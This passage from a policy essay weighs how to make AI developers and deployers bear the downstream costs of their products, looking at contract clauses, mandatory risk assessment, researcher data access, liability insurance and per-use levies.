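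For the same reason, the agency can't enforce any of the promises the companies made to each other. If the app company breaks the developer's ban on impersonation, the developer can close the app company's account, but it doesn't have to, and it would lose a customer by doing so. Applicants, maintainers and publishers usually can't enforce these promises either.

Companies can write rights for outsiders into their contracts. A simpler improvement would be a clause requiring large deployers to publish how many comments, applications or reports their products send. Such a clause would fit well in the model contract terms that the AI Act allows the AI Office to publish for suppliers of high-risk systems. However, those terms are voluntary, and an app that drafts letters to an agency would probably not count as high-risk.

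### Proposals for closing the gaps

*Mandatory risk assessment.* In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

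The charge has some basis, since compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. An assessment that cost $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10% at one that earns $50 million. A revenue threshold like California's largely removes that problem, but the biggest companies could still have too much say over what the tests measure, so the regulator needs its own experts.

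Amodei's plan is mainly about very powerful models, and it would not lead anyone to measure downstream effects such as a change in the number of submissions a journal receives. A law on those effects would need outcome measures and new assessments as use grows.

*Access to data.* Raman and colleagues recommend that companies that supply models disclose whom they supply, or at least release enough information for outside researchers to study the effects. They also recommend that deployers disclose information about their users and how they personalise their products, and test for unfairness in practice. They acknowledge that disclosure doesn't guarantee anyone will act on it, and that it can expose sensitive information and burden small firms.

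This proposal best fits the hiring example, where the overlap is invisible until someone combines the records. It also has a precedent in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. A similar right for AI would cost far less than compensating everyone affected and would produce the evidence that any compensation scheme needs.

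An insurer that has to pay for harm has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But liability insurance pays only what the customer legally owes, so it doesn't cover losses that courts don't compensate. The risk is also hard to insure when many customers rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than five is about 0.05%. If all 100 depend on one model and fail together, there is a 1% chance of 100 claims totaling $100 million. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

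Levies can fund compensation without requiring people to prove which company caused their loss. The United States taxes vaccines to compensate people they injure, and many European countries charge a levy on copying devices to pay authors and musicians. The new Product Liability Directive allows national compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who can't recover because the liable company can't be found or is insolvent. It does not create a fund for economic losses.

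A levy works best when it matches the cost an activity imposes. The flooded agency could charge the app company $2 for each letter its staff have to read separately, which is the cost of their time. The company would then owe $2 million for a million letters, so it would instead spend $50,000 to group them by argument. Charging only platforms that send thousands of letters would keep the consultation free for a resident writing alone. In the United States, the charge would still face objections under the constitutional right to petition the government.

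A general tax on AI developers would be a poor substitute, because it would charge as much for a harmless translation as for the millionth letter. It would make more sense as a way to fund shared resources that many models draw on, such as public forums and free software. Companies could pay according to their share of use, and an independent body would have to decide who receives the money. Without fixed rules, the fund would probably favour large publishers, which have the most lobbyists, over volunteer maintainers, who have almost none.
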